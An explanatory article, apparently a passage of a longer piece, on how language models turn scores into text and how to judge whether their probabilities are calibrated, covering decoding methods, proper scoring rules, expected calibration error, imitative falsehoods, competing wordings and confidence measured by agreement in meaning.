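# Calibrated uncertainty in autoregressive language models, and why a sampled token cannot be retracted

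## How a language model chooses words, and what calibration means

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. To produce an answer, a separate, much simpler program picks one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Once added, a piece normally stays for good. The model is called autoregressive because each new piece depends on everything before it, including the pieces the model produced.

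The network outputs probabilities, and a probability is calibrated if it matches how often the predicted event happens. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of those days, counted over many days. Applying this idea to a language model takes some care because the model's probabilities are for the next token, while the reader mostly wants to know whether the answer is true.

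### From scores to text

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words or symbols, all from a fixed vocabulary that runs to tens of thousands of entries. The cuts can fall in odd places. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that a model may receive the word DEEPSEEK as D, EEP, SEE and K, and they see in this one reason why some models have trouble counting letters. (In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 put the number of Ds in that word at 2 or 3.)

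At each step the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function by the name of softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

p(token i) = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ)

The resulting probabilities add up to 1, and each is above zero, even for a token that would be absurd in that place. This list is called the next-token distribution. It depends on the prefix, which is the prompt plus everything generated so far.

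Suppose that after the prefix "The capital of Australia is", the network gives Canberra a score of 2, Sydney 1 and Melbourne 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. If we ignore all other tokens, the total is 11.11, so Canberra gets a probability of 7.39/11.11, or 66.5%. The other columns of the table use the same scores with different settings, which are explained in the next paragraph.

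| Token | Score | Softmax | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-p with p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% | 50.6% | 73.1% |
| Sydney | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% | 30.7% | 26.9% |
| Melbourne | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% | 18.6% | 0% |

Decoding, a procedure outside the network, uses the next-token distributions to produce text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which here is Canberra. Plain sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it prints Sydney about one time in four. Temperature is a number by which the decoder divides all the scores before the softmax. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and one above 1 flattens it. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales what remains. With p = 0.9, it keeps Canberra and Sydney, which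 total 91%, and drops Melbourne.

A whole answer is a sequence of such draws. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the answer y, then

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

or, for short, the product over all positions t of p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁). This is the chain rule of probability. Suppose that after "Canberra" the model gives 90% to a full stop, and after the full stop 80% to the marker that ends the text. The three-token answer then has a probability of 0.665 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 48%. A sampler never has to list all possible answers to draw one of them fairly. As *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) notes, it only has to draw each token in turn until the end marker comes up. Nor does the product assume anything special about language, because any probability distribution over texts whatsoever factors in this way.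 Kalai and colleagues use that fact against the habit of blaming a model's errors on its being "autocomplete": in purely statistical terms, they argue, producing one word at a time is no more significant in a model than in a human speaker.

Top-p sampling discards part of the distribution the network computed because the two obvious alternatives can produce bad text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) tested both on GPT-2, OpenAI's model of that year, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. Beam search, which keeps a set of the most probable partial texts at each step to find a very probable whole, repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Plain sampling from the same prompt produced gibberish about "Bolivian Cavalleros". Beam search kept repeating itself because the probability of a phrase rose each time it appeared. Plain sampling failed because of the tail of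 the distribution, which contains thousands of tokens whose small probabilities add up. If the tail holds just 1% of the probability at each step, a passage of 200 tokens will contain at least one tail token 87% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Top-k sampling also cuts off the tail, by keeping a fixed number k of tokens. But a fixed number is too small where hundreds of continuations would be reasonable and too large where only one would, so Holtzman and colleagues let the number vary in top-p.

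GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, and its gibberish is not typical of a current model. But the decoder also changes how often an answer appears in current models. At temperature 0.5, the toy model prints Sydney less than half as often as its own distribution implies, and under greedy decoding it never prints any of the wrong cities, which together had 33.5% of the probability. Any statement about whether "the model's probabilities" are calibrated therefore has to specify whether it means the probabilities before or after the decoding settings are applied.

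### How training sets the probabilities

The scores depend on a very large number of adjustable values inside the network, which developers set in two stages. In pretraining, the network predicts each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. For each prediction, the training program computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the actual next token. Training adjusts these values to reduce the average penalty, called the cross-entropy loss. Variants exist, but *RLP* (2025) still describes next-token prediction as the standard objective.

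A case with only two outcomes shows what this loss pushes towards. Imagine a prefix that occurs 100 times in the training text, followed 70 times by "tea" and 30 times by "coffee". The network cannot tell the occasions apart, so it has to give "tea" the same probability q each time. Its average loss is

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

| q, the probability given to "tea" | Average loss |
|---|---|
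| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |

The slope of L is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero when 0.7(1 − q) = 0.3q, so q = 0.7. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so this is the only minimum. Setting q to 1 would make the loss infinite, because "coffee" would have probability zero and yet it does turn up. This loss uses the logarithmic scoring rule, which DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, list among the strictly proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability he really holds.

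The frequency here is how often a statement appears in the training text. If a quarter of the relevant sentences name Sydney as Australia's capital, the loss is lowest when the model gives Sydney a quarter of the probability, even though the capital is Canberra.

Pretraining produces a base model, which makes a poor assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that a base model asked for the capital of Italy may well continue with more quiz questions, because one quiz question usually follows another in its training data. Post-training teaches the model to answer instead. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning on examples of instructions with good responses, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains uses the same next-token loss as pretraining. After that the objective changes. In preference tuning, people compare pairs of answers and the developers shift the model towards the preferred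 ones. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code with tests, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Neither method trains the model to match a frequency, so we can no longer use the tea and coffee calculation to predict where the probabilities will end up.

### What calibration is

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) describes a test of a weather forecaster's calibration. From a very long run of forecasts, we select all the days on which he put the chance of rain close to some value, say 30%, and calculate what fraction of them had rain. We do the same for every other value he uses, then plot the observed frequency against the forecast. If the points lie on the diagonal, the forecaster is well calibrated.

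The version for neural networks replaces rain with being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

If a model is calibrated, 80 of every 100 answers it gives at 80% confidence should be right. With finite data, few answers share exactly the same confidence, so researchers group them into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and plot the accuracy in each bin against confidence. This plot, called a reliability diagram, doesn't show how many answers each bin contains, so a bin with three answers looks the same as one with three thousand.

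Expected calibration error, or ECE, summarizes the diagram in one number. It is the average of the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of all answers. Here is the calculation for 20 invented answers at three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 8 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.075 |
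| 70% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 40% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.050 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.15, or 15 percentage points. A cruder check, comparing average confidence (75%) with average accuracy (70%) over all 20 answers, would make the model look almost well calibrated. That gap is small because the model is overconfident in the first two rows and underconfident in the third, and these errors partly cancel. Errors can also cancel within a single bin, where the ECE doesn't detect them, so the ECE depends somewhat on where the researcher draws the bin boundaries.

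Twenty answers are also far too few to show that a source is miscalibrated. A perfectly calibrated source that gives five answers at 40% confidence would still get three or more right about 32% of the time by chance.

Calibration is therefore a property of a model together with a set of questions. One answer at 70% confidence is either right or wrong, and neither result contradicts the 70%. Dawid considers this an advantage, because nobody has to work out the "true" probability of rain on a particular Tuesday, which may not be a meaningful quantity anyway. But whether a model is calibrated can depend on which questions are in the set. Suppose it rains on half of all days, but wet and dry spells last, so that 80% of the days after a rainy day are rainy too. A forecaster who says 50% every morning is calibrated over the year but off by 30 points on the days after rain. Similarly, suppose a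 language model has 75% confidence in every answer and is right on 90% of geography questions and 60% of legal ones. It is calibrated on an even mixture of the two but not on either subject alone. A lawyer who relied on the published figure for the mixture would expect 75% of the model's legal answers to be right, when only 60% are.

### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

The forecaster who says 50% every day has a more basic defect, which is that he never distinguishes one day from another. DeGroot and Fienberg call someone who always states the long-run frequency of rain "well-calibrated but clearly useless". His forecasts lack discrimination, the ability of a confidence score to separate right answers from wrong ones (or wet days from dry ones), whatever its numerical scale.

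Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, make the separation exact with an example in which it rains on odd days and stays dry on even days. They score forecasters by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. The score is the sum of two parts. The calibration part measures how far each stated percentage is from the actual frequency of rain on the days that received it. The refinement part measures how much the outcomes vary among those days. Lower is better for the score and for both parts.

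| Forecast on odd / even days | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% / 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The forecaster in the bottom row is miscalibrated, since it always rains when he says 75%, but he is much more useful than the perfectly calibrated forecaster above him. His forecasts are also easy to correct by reading every 75% as 100% and every 25% as 0%. Relabelling can't improve the constant 50% forecast, because it doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Foster and Hart conclude that calibration alone is the wrong test of expertise. A 1998 theorem by Foster and Vohra supports this conclusion by showing that a forecaster can guarantee good calibration in the long run without knowing anything about the weather.

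A common measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The constant forecaster scores 0.5, the same as chance, and the other two score 1. The 20 answers in the ECE example score 0.62, not much better than chance.

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is also separate from calibration. Dividing all of a network's scores by the same positive number changes its confidence but not which answer ranks first. Engineers fit this number, again called the temperature, on held-out data to improve calibration, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this leaves accuracy unchanged. Accuracy can even improve while calibration gets worse. When Guo and colleagues compared a small, old image classifier with a much deeper one, the deeper network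 was more accurate but much more overconfident.

That result seems to conflict with the argument from cross-entropy, because these classifiers were trained on the same kind of loss. But the argument holds only "on average over the data", and the data here are the training examples. A network large enough to get nearly all of them right can keep lowering its training loss by becoming more confident in those answers. It then becomes more confident about new images too, where that confidence is less often justified. In one of the training runs, the error on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on those images rose.

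Base language models seem to be better calibrated, and Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Take all the texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply their probabilities by a factor s, and rescale all probabilities so they add up to 1 again. At s = 1, the slope of the loss equals the total probability the model gives to those texts minus their real share of the training distribution. If the two differ, a small change in s lowers the loss, so training had not yet minimized it. The argument assumes a model flexible enough to make this adjustment, and it covers only one threshold, which is a weaker condition than a low ECE. Still, it fits OpenAI's 2023 report that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse after it.

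Newer measurements on open models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six models in their base and post-trained versions on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. All six became more accurate but worse calibrated with post-training. With the usual chat format, calibration worsened least in Llama 3.1 (70B), whose ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109, and most in Gemma 3 (4B), whose ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.421 while its accuracy went up from 49% to 58%. The paper counts the probability of each of the four options as a separate forecast, so a model that gave 25% to every option would earn a perfect ECE of zero. The base models' accuracy, up to 81%, rules out this explanation for their low ECE.

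All of this concerns multiple-choice questions with answers A to D, where a token probability can double as a confidence. Most of what people ask a language model has no such list of options. The first question is therefore whether anything the model provides tracks how often its claims are true. The candidates are its token probabilities, the share of its sampled answers that agree in meaning, its internal states, and the percentage it writes when a user asks for one. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds base models remarkably well calibrated when confidence is measured by agreement in meaning. Even when a model is well calibrated, a sampler will sometimes draw a token like the one for Sydney, which had a probability of 24.5%, and every later token will depend on it. The second question is why standard decoding never takes such a token back, when that matters, and what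 changes if a program may delete it.

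## The probability of a wording and the probability that a claim is true

It is tempting to read the probability that a language model gives an answer as the chance that the answer is true. The reasoning behind this has three premises:

1. The model's token probabilities match how often people write each continuation.
2. Most of what people write on a question is true.
3. We can convert the probability of a string of words into the probability of the claim it makes.

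If all three held, a model's most probable answer would usually be true. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, start from a short version of this argument, which they call too simple. In this version, models learn from mostly correct data, so correct continuations ought to get more probability than incorrect ones.

Premise 1 is roughly right for base models, before post-training and decoding settings change the probabilities. But even a base model may not have learned the frequencies well. When Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, asked GPT-3 for 1241 × 123, it answered 14812 instead of 152,643. It made this error because it had not learned multiplication well enough from its data, not because the training objective favours the wrong answer. Better training reduces such errors, so we can assume that premise 1 holds perfectly and examine the rest of the argument.

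### When the text is wrong

Suppose that 60% of the texts that answer the question "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" say that you may get arthritis, which is a misconception, and the other 40% say that you won't. A model that predicts text perfectly would give the arthritis answer a probability of 60%. Plain sampling would then print the false answer 60% of the time, and greedy decoding would print it every time. More training on the same text can't fix this, because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the 60/40 split.

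Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is likely under the training text. They wrote 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a misconception, on subjects from health to conspiracy theories. The largest GPT-3 did best when given a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, and was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 wrote that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and the largest wrote that you will have seven years of bad luck. The larger models did better than the smaller ones on control questions that had the same form but didn't involve a misconception, so the form of the questions probably didn't make them less truthful.

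The 58% is not a general error rate, because Lin and colleagues tested 437 of the questions on GPT-3 beforehand and threw out those it consistently got right. The models are also at least five years old, and most had no post-training. But the mechanism doesn't depend on a model's age, because a model that predicts text better also predicts popular mistakes better.

The answer can still be right when most of the text is false, though. Suppose only 40% of texts give the right date for a battle, and the other 60% are split evenly among six wrong dates. The right date then has a probability of 40% and each wrong one has 10%, so greedy decoding gets it right every time. Greedy decoding goes wrong when a single wrong answer is more common than the right one. This is more likely with a misconception, where the false texts all give the same answer, than with careless errors, which tend to vary.

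This effect can make a model appear to favour the truth when it only copies frequencies. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes training text that is half right, with the other half spread over N wrong strings. A copying model gives the right string probability 0.5 and each wrong one 0.5/N, so the right string wins every one-to-one comparison once N is at least 2. The paper therefore compared the right string with all the wrong ones together. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters still favoured the right answer, scoring 59.0%, while models with 3.5 to 26 million did no better than chance. In larger models, the result depended on how the errors in the training text were chosen. When they followed a pattern the model could learn, the score moved from 5 points above the neutral level to 7 points below it.

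False statements also cluster. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) used a collection of news articles in which annotators had labelled each event mentioned. Among the mentions with a definite label, about 2.1% were "certain-false", and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if the labels were independent. The labels record whether an event happened according to the article, so the 2.1% only roughly approximates the share of false claims. The clustering matters for premise 2 because a model's probabilities depend on the prefix. If a prompt reads like a post on a conspiracy forum, the relevant frequencies are those of conspiracy forums, however accurate the rest of the web is.

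### One claim, many wordings

Premise 3 fails even if every text in the training data is true. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) uses the example question "What is the most populous nation in North America?" Here is how a model might divide its probability among the possible answers, using invented numbers.

| Wording | Probability |
|---|---|
| the United States | 30% |
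| the USA | 25% |
| the United States of America | 20% |
| America | 14.9% |
| the U.S. of A. | 0.1% |
| Canada | 6% |
| Mexico | 4% |

The right country has 90% of the probability, but no single wording of it has more than 30%. A reader who treats the probability of the printed answer as the model's confidence will greatly underestimate how sure the model is. Comparing the probabilities of wordings can also rank the answers incorrectly. In a multiple-choice test with the options "the U.S. of A." and "Canada", a program that picks the more probable string picks Canada. Holtzman and colleagues report that GPT-3 makes this mistake, but answers correctly when the option reads "USA".

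Their remedy is to divide the probability of each option after the question by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is:". Suppose "the U.S. of A." has a probability of 0.1% after the question and 0.001% after the generic phrase, while "Canada" has 6% and 3%. "The U.S. of A." then scores 0.1/0.001 = 100 and "Canada" scores 6/3 = 2, so the right option wins. With the largest GPT-3, this method raised accuracy from 33% to 58% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but lowered it from 74% to 63% on the easy part of ARC, another science test. The method can rank the options, but a score of 100 is not a probability, so the scores don't measure how likely the top option is to be right.

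Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a limit on the effect of competing wordings. Competition can change which option is chosen only if the probability outside the options is at least as large as the gap between the top two. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has 55%, "puddle" has 35% and all the strings that aren't options share the other 10%. Even if that 10% consisted entirely of synonyms for "puddle", the total for "puddle" would be 45%, and "whirlpool bath" would still win. In the table above, "the U.S. of A." and "Canada" are 5.9 points apart and leave 93.9% outside the options, so competition could change the choice.

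Listing the options in the prompt and adding a couple of solved examples moves most of the probability onto the options. With instruction-tuned models and two examples, competition between wordings could have affected at most 5% of the choices on each of the three datasets that Wiegreffe and colleagues used. Yet accuracy did not always improve, and it dropped substantially in two models without instruction tuning, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie. Competing wordings were evidently not the main cause of those two models' errors.

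The probability of a wording also falls with its length. If each of the 25 tokens in a true sentence has a probability of 80%, the whole sentence has a probability of 0.8²⁵, or about 0.4%. The toy model of the previous section gave the wrong answer "Sydney" a probability of 24.5%, about 65 times as much. At 100 tokens, the probability is about one in five billion. A common correction is the geometric mean per token, which is 80% here at any length, but it gives every token equal weight. Suppose another 25-token sentence has 24 routine words at 99% and a date at 5%. Its mean is 88%, higher than the first sentence's, although the date is the only informative token and is close to a guess.

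True claims also compete with each other for probability. After "Marie Curie was born in", "Warsaw", "Poland" and "1867" all lead to true statements. The chance of each statement being true can be close to 100%, but the next-token probabilities of the three words can't add up to more than 100%. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) states that a language model outputs one distribution over its whole vocabulary, not a separate probability that each continuation is valid.

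Even if someone could add up the probabilities of every wording of a claim, the total would be the probability that the model produces the claim. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that this need not equal the confidence that the claim is right, even in an ideal system. For example, a system might have calibrated confidences of 70% in one answer and 30% in the only alternative. It would be right 70% of the time if it always gave the first answer, but only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) if it sampled in proportion to its confidence. A system built for accuracy would therefore produce the first answer with probability 1, and its output probabilities would no longer show the 70%. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports that grouping sampled answers by meaning gives well-calibrated confidences in base models, but this is an empirical finding that premise 3 does not guarantee.

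### Wording, chance and missing knowledge

A token can have a low probability for several reasons, and the number alone doesn't distinguish them. In each row of this table, a hypothetical model gives two possible next words a probability of 50% each.

| Source of the uncertainty | Text so far | Next word | Would knowing more help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "To get to work, many Londoners take the" | Tube / Underground | No, both are right |
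| Chance | "She is about to toss a fair coin, and it will land on" | heads / tails | No, 50% is the right probability |
| Missing knowledge | "The village chess champion of 1931 was Mr" | Harris / Howard | Yes, at most one is right |

Only the last row shows a gap in what the model has learned. A program that flagged every token below 60% as doubtful would flag all three.

Chance is the easiest of these to test because the text can specify the right probability. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts in which someone reaches blindly into a bag of marbles, for instance 98 blue and 99 red, and the model has to complete the colour. Red should get a probability of 50.2%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. The full test had 165,000 marble problems, plus word problems (such as lightning striking a grove with 17 spruces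 and 99 cedars) and requests for a random number from an interval.

None of the 12 models did well. The score measured the distance between a model's probabilities and the correct ones, so zero is perfect. On the marbles, the best model, GPT-3.5, scored 0.30. A rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous colour scored 0.15, and even a rule that draws its probabilities at random scored 0.27. Many of the errors followed a pattern unrelated to the numbers. GPT-4o-mini often chose the first option in the prompt, and Llama 3.1 (8B) often chose the second.

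These were instruction-tuned models, and instruction tuning seems to cause much of the problem. Lovering and colleagues used entropy to measure how spread out the probabilities were. Entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. On the marble problems, the tuned versions averaged 0.50 bits less entropy than the base versions, and only 47% of the entropy of the stated odds. The base models are harder to judge because they gave the two colours together only 30% to 54% of the probability, with the rest going to other continuations of the sentence.

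Failing this test doesn't show that a model fails to match the frequencies of text (premise 1), because people don't choose the outcomes in their stories by drawing lots. In a story, a heroine who holds one of a thousand raffle tickets may well win. Lovering and colleagues say that they are testing a norm, that the probabilities should follow the stated odds. This use of "calibrated" also differs from agreement between confidence and accuracy. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) applies the word to the entropy of an entire generated text, and mentions others who use it for removing a model's built-in preference for certain tokens.

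Models newer than GPT-4o have the same trouble. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, cite work from the same year in which frontier models could turn a supplied random seed into a draw from a requested distribution but could not sample from that distribution directly. They trained 12 open models, of up to 27 billion parameters, on prompts asking for one random number from a named distribution. For distributions that had not appeared in this training, the error typically fell to between a half and a quarter of its earlier level. When asked for, say, a random city, the models also spread their probability over many more first tokens, though some became worse at arithmetic. The narrow distributions are therefore largely a product of how developers train these models, and a 99.7% probability on a marble isn't evidence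 that the model has special knowledge about the bag.

### Isolating the factual part

*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) uses a measure called claim-conditioned probability to isolate the part of a token's uncertainty that concerns facts. The measure is meant to exclude uncertainty about which kind of claim the model makes next and how it words that claim, leaving only uncertainty about the claim's content.

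The method takes the most probable alternatives to a word and puts each of them in its place. A second, smaller model, trained to compare pairs of sentences, then judges whether the new version implies the original, contradicts it or does neither. Suppose a model has written "He graduated in law", and these were its options after "in":

| Word | Probability | Compared with "law" |
|---|---|---|
| law | 40% | same claim |
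| jurisprudence | 10% | same claim |
| economics | 15% | contradicts it |
| history | 10% | contradicts it |
| 1998 | 25% | a different kind of claim |

The claim-conditioned probability of a word is

(total for words that keep the meaning) / (total for words that keep or contradict it)

For "law" this is (40 + 10) / (40 + 10 + 15 + 10) = 50/75, or 67%, compared with a raw probability of 40%. The calculation leaves out "1998" because a sentence about the year would not have conflicted with one about the subject.

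For a whole claim, the program multiplies the values of its words, counting words such as "the" and "in" as 1, and highlights the claim if the result is too low. Fadeeva and colleagues tested this on biographies written by seven models in four languages, and an automatic fact-checker provided most of the verdicts. They report strong improvements over simpler scores, including the plain product of token probabilities. In a biography of Madonna, their method highlighted an incorrect number of awards, while the plain product highlighted a correct claim. When checked against human judgements, the method was competitive with a tool that looks up facts in an external source.

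This score flags possible errors better than the raw probability does, but premise 3 still fails. Multiplying over words still penalizes claims with more content words, which is why the program needs a threshold tuned on examples with known answers. The score also doesn't distinguish chance from missing knowledge, since "heads" and "tails" contradict each other just as "law" and "economics" do. Nor does the method fix premise 2. If nearly all the training text repeats a misconception, the alternatives that contradict it have very little probability, and the misconception gets a high score.

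### Whether likelier answers are right more often

Despite these objections, probability could still be a useful guide to correctness in practice. Zenn and Geiping tested this on six datasets covering competition mathematics (MATH500), graduate-level science (GPQA), three subjects from MMLU, medical exam questions (MedQA), programming (HumanEval) and instruction following (IFEval). They list 14 models, counting base and post-trained versions separately, although a summary in the same paper gives the number as 12. All the models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

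They compared eight decoding methods. Four change each next-token distribution: low temperature, top-k, top-p, and ε-sampling, which drops every token below a fixed probability. Beam search and best-of-N look for the most probable whole answer. Best-of-N does this by sampling N answers and keeping the most probable one. The last two, scalable power sampling and power-SMC, approximate a distribution that raises the probability of each whole answer to a power α and rescales the results. An α above 1 shifts probability toward the answers that were already most probable. Lowering the temperature does something similar one token at a time, but in general no temperature gives the same distribution over whole answers.

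Zenn and Geiping took the logarithm of each answer's probability, which avoids very small numbers, and checked whether the answer was right. The result depended on what they compared.

| What varies | What stays fixed | Are likelier answers right more often? |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Dataset, model, decoding method and its setting | Usually yes |
| The setting, such as the temperature | Dataset, model, decoding method | About as often no as yes |
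| The decoding method | Dataset, model | Not reliably |
| The sampled answer | Question, model, decoding method | On average no, except on MATH500 |

Across questions, the relationship was strongest on MATH500. In one 8-billion-parameter base model, average log-probability and accuracy were almost perfectly correlated when the answers were sorted into ten bins by probability. Averaging over bins hides a lot of scatter, and the correlations for individual answers were weaker but followed the same pattern. Using the average log-probability per token, to account for answer length, made little difference to the rank correlations. Length was a possible explanation because hard problems might lead to long and therefore improbable answers.

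The main exception was IFEval, where more probable answers from base models were right less often. Post-trained models had mostly positive correlations on all six datasets. Zenn and Geiping find this somewhat surprising because base models are reputed to be better calibrated, though a correlation measures discrimination rather than calibration. The correlation also tended to be lower on tasks where the model was less accurate, which is where a warning would have been most useful.

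Pushing the decoder towards likelier text helped much less. Changing a method's setting almost always changed the probability of the answers, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. No method reliably beat plain sampling at a temperature of 0.25 on all the datasets, even when Zenn and Geiping picked each method's best setting after seeing the results. The power methods found likelier answers, but these were not always more accurate, and some token-by-token methods gave less likely answers that were right more often.

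A model's likelier answers can be right more often across questions even when choosing the likeliest answer to a single question doesn't improve accuracy. Suppose its answers to an easy question all have a log-probability near −5 and 90% are right, while its answers to a hard question are near −40 and 20% are right. Across the two questions, likelier answers are right more often. But on the hard question, the right answers are no likelier than the wrong ones, so choosing the likeliest still gives a right answer only 20% of the time.

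For the power distribution there is an exact version of this point. For a single question, if α rises slightly, then

rate of change of accuracy = covariance between being right and log-probability

where the covariance is taken over the answers to that question. Sharpening helps only if the likelier answers to the same question are right more often. When Zenn and Geiping drew 32 answers to each question and correlated probability with correctness, the results were spread symmetrically around zero, with a positive average only on MATH500. Questions that the model mostly got right tended to have higher correlations, but with a great deal of overlap.

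A developer could therefore use an answer's probability to decide which questions to pass on to a human, provided the model is reasonably good at the task. But this probability is a poor way to choose between two answers to the same question. Zenn and Geiping also tried using it for voting, where a program samples many answers and returns the most common one. Giving the more probable answers a larger vote often made the result worse than counting all answers equally.

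## Confidence in a meaning rather than a wording

When a program samples many answers and returns the most common one, that answer's share of the samples can also serve as a confidence score. The model strongly favours an answer that appears in 45 of 50 samples, but not one that appears in only 15. Grouping the answers by meaning before counting stops different wordings from splitting an answer's share, so "the USA" and "the United States" count as the same answer.

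### Counting meanings

Semantic confidence is the fraction of a model's sampled answers that have the most common meaning. Suppose a program asks a model for the capital of Australia 50 times, starting afresh each time, and gets these results.

| Answer | Times sampled | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 18 | Canberra |
| It's Canberra. | 9 | Canberra |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra. | 8 | Canberra |
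| Sydney | 8 | Sydney |
| I think it's Sydney. | 3 | Sydney |
| Melbourne | 4 | Melbourne |

Of the 50 answers, 35 mean Canberra, 11 Sydney and 4 Melbourne. The semantic confidence in Canberra is therefore 70%, although no single wording makes up more than 36% of the answers.

These counts estimate the probability that the model produces each meaning. For a question x, that probability is

P(meaning k | x) = Σ p(z | x), summed over all answers z that mean k

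The estimate is fairly rough. If the true share is 70%, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points with 50 samples and 14.5 with 10.

A model is semantically calibrated if, among the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%, the most frequent meaning is right 70% of the time, and the same holds at every other confidence level. Only the most frequent meaning counts, so the model in the example gets the Australian question right even though 15 of its 50 answers were wrong.

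To measure confidence in a meaning, researchers must decide which answers mean the same thing. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple compare short mathematical answers directly. For trivia, they use a second language model to shorten full-sentence answers and judge which ones agree. They instruct it, for example, to shorten "Seattle, Washington" to "Seattle". A stricter or looser judge would group the answers differently, which would change the measured confidence.

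### Semantic entropy and repeated errors

A related score, semantic entropy, uses the sizes of all the groups instead of just the largest. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. The score is then

semantic entropy = −Σ P(k) ln P(k), summed over all meanings k

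For the 50 answers above, this is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.22 ln 0.22 + 0.08 ln 0.08), or 0.78. If we treated each of the six wordings as a separate meaning, it would be 1.63. Farquhar and colleagues mainly estimate P(k) from the token probabilities of the sampled answers, but counting the answers in each group worked about as well. Counting also works for a model whose developer doesn't reveal its probabilities.

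Two questions with the same semantic confidence can have very different entropies. If 70% of the answers agree and the other 30% all give the same alternative, the entropy is 0.61. If the other 30% are split evenly among 15 alternatives, it is 1.42. We can test how well entropy separates right answers from wrong ones, but not whether it is calibrated, because an entropy of, say, 0.78 doesn't predict any particular rate of right answers.

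Farquhar and colleagues tested this with six chat models on five sets of questions, sampling ten answers to each question. On average, a right answer had lower semantic entropy than a wrong one 79% of the time. The figure was 69% for entropy computed over wordings, and 70% for the model's own rating of whether its answer was true. Some of the remaining mistakes came from how the program grouped answers by meaning. When some samples gave the launch date of a broadcaster's digital service as 1998 and others gave it as 1 October 1998, the program treated these as conflicting and flagged a correct answer.

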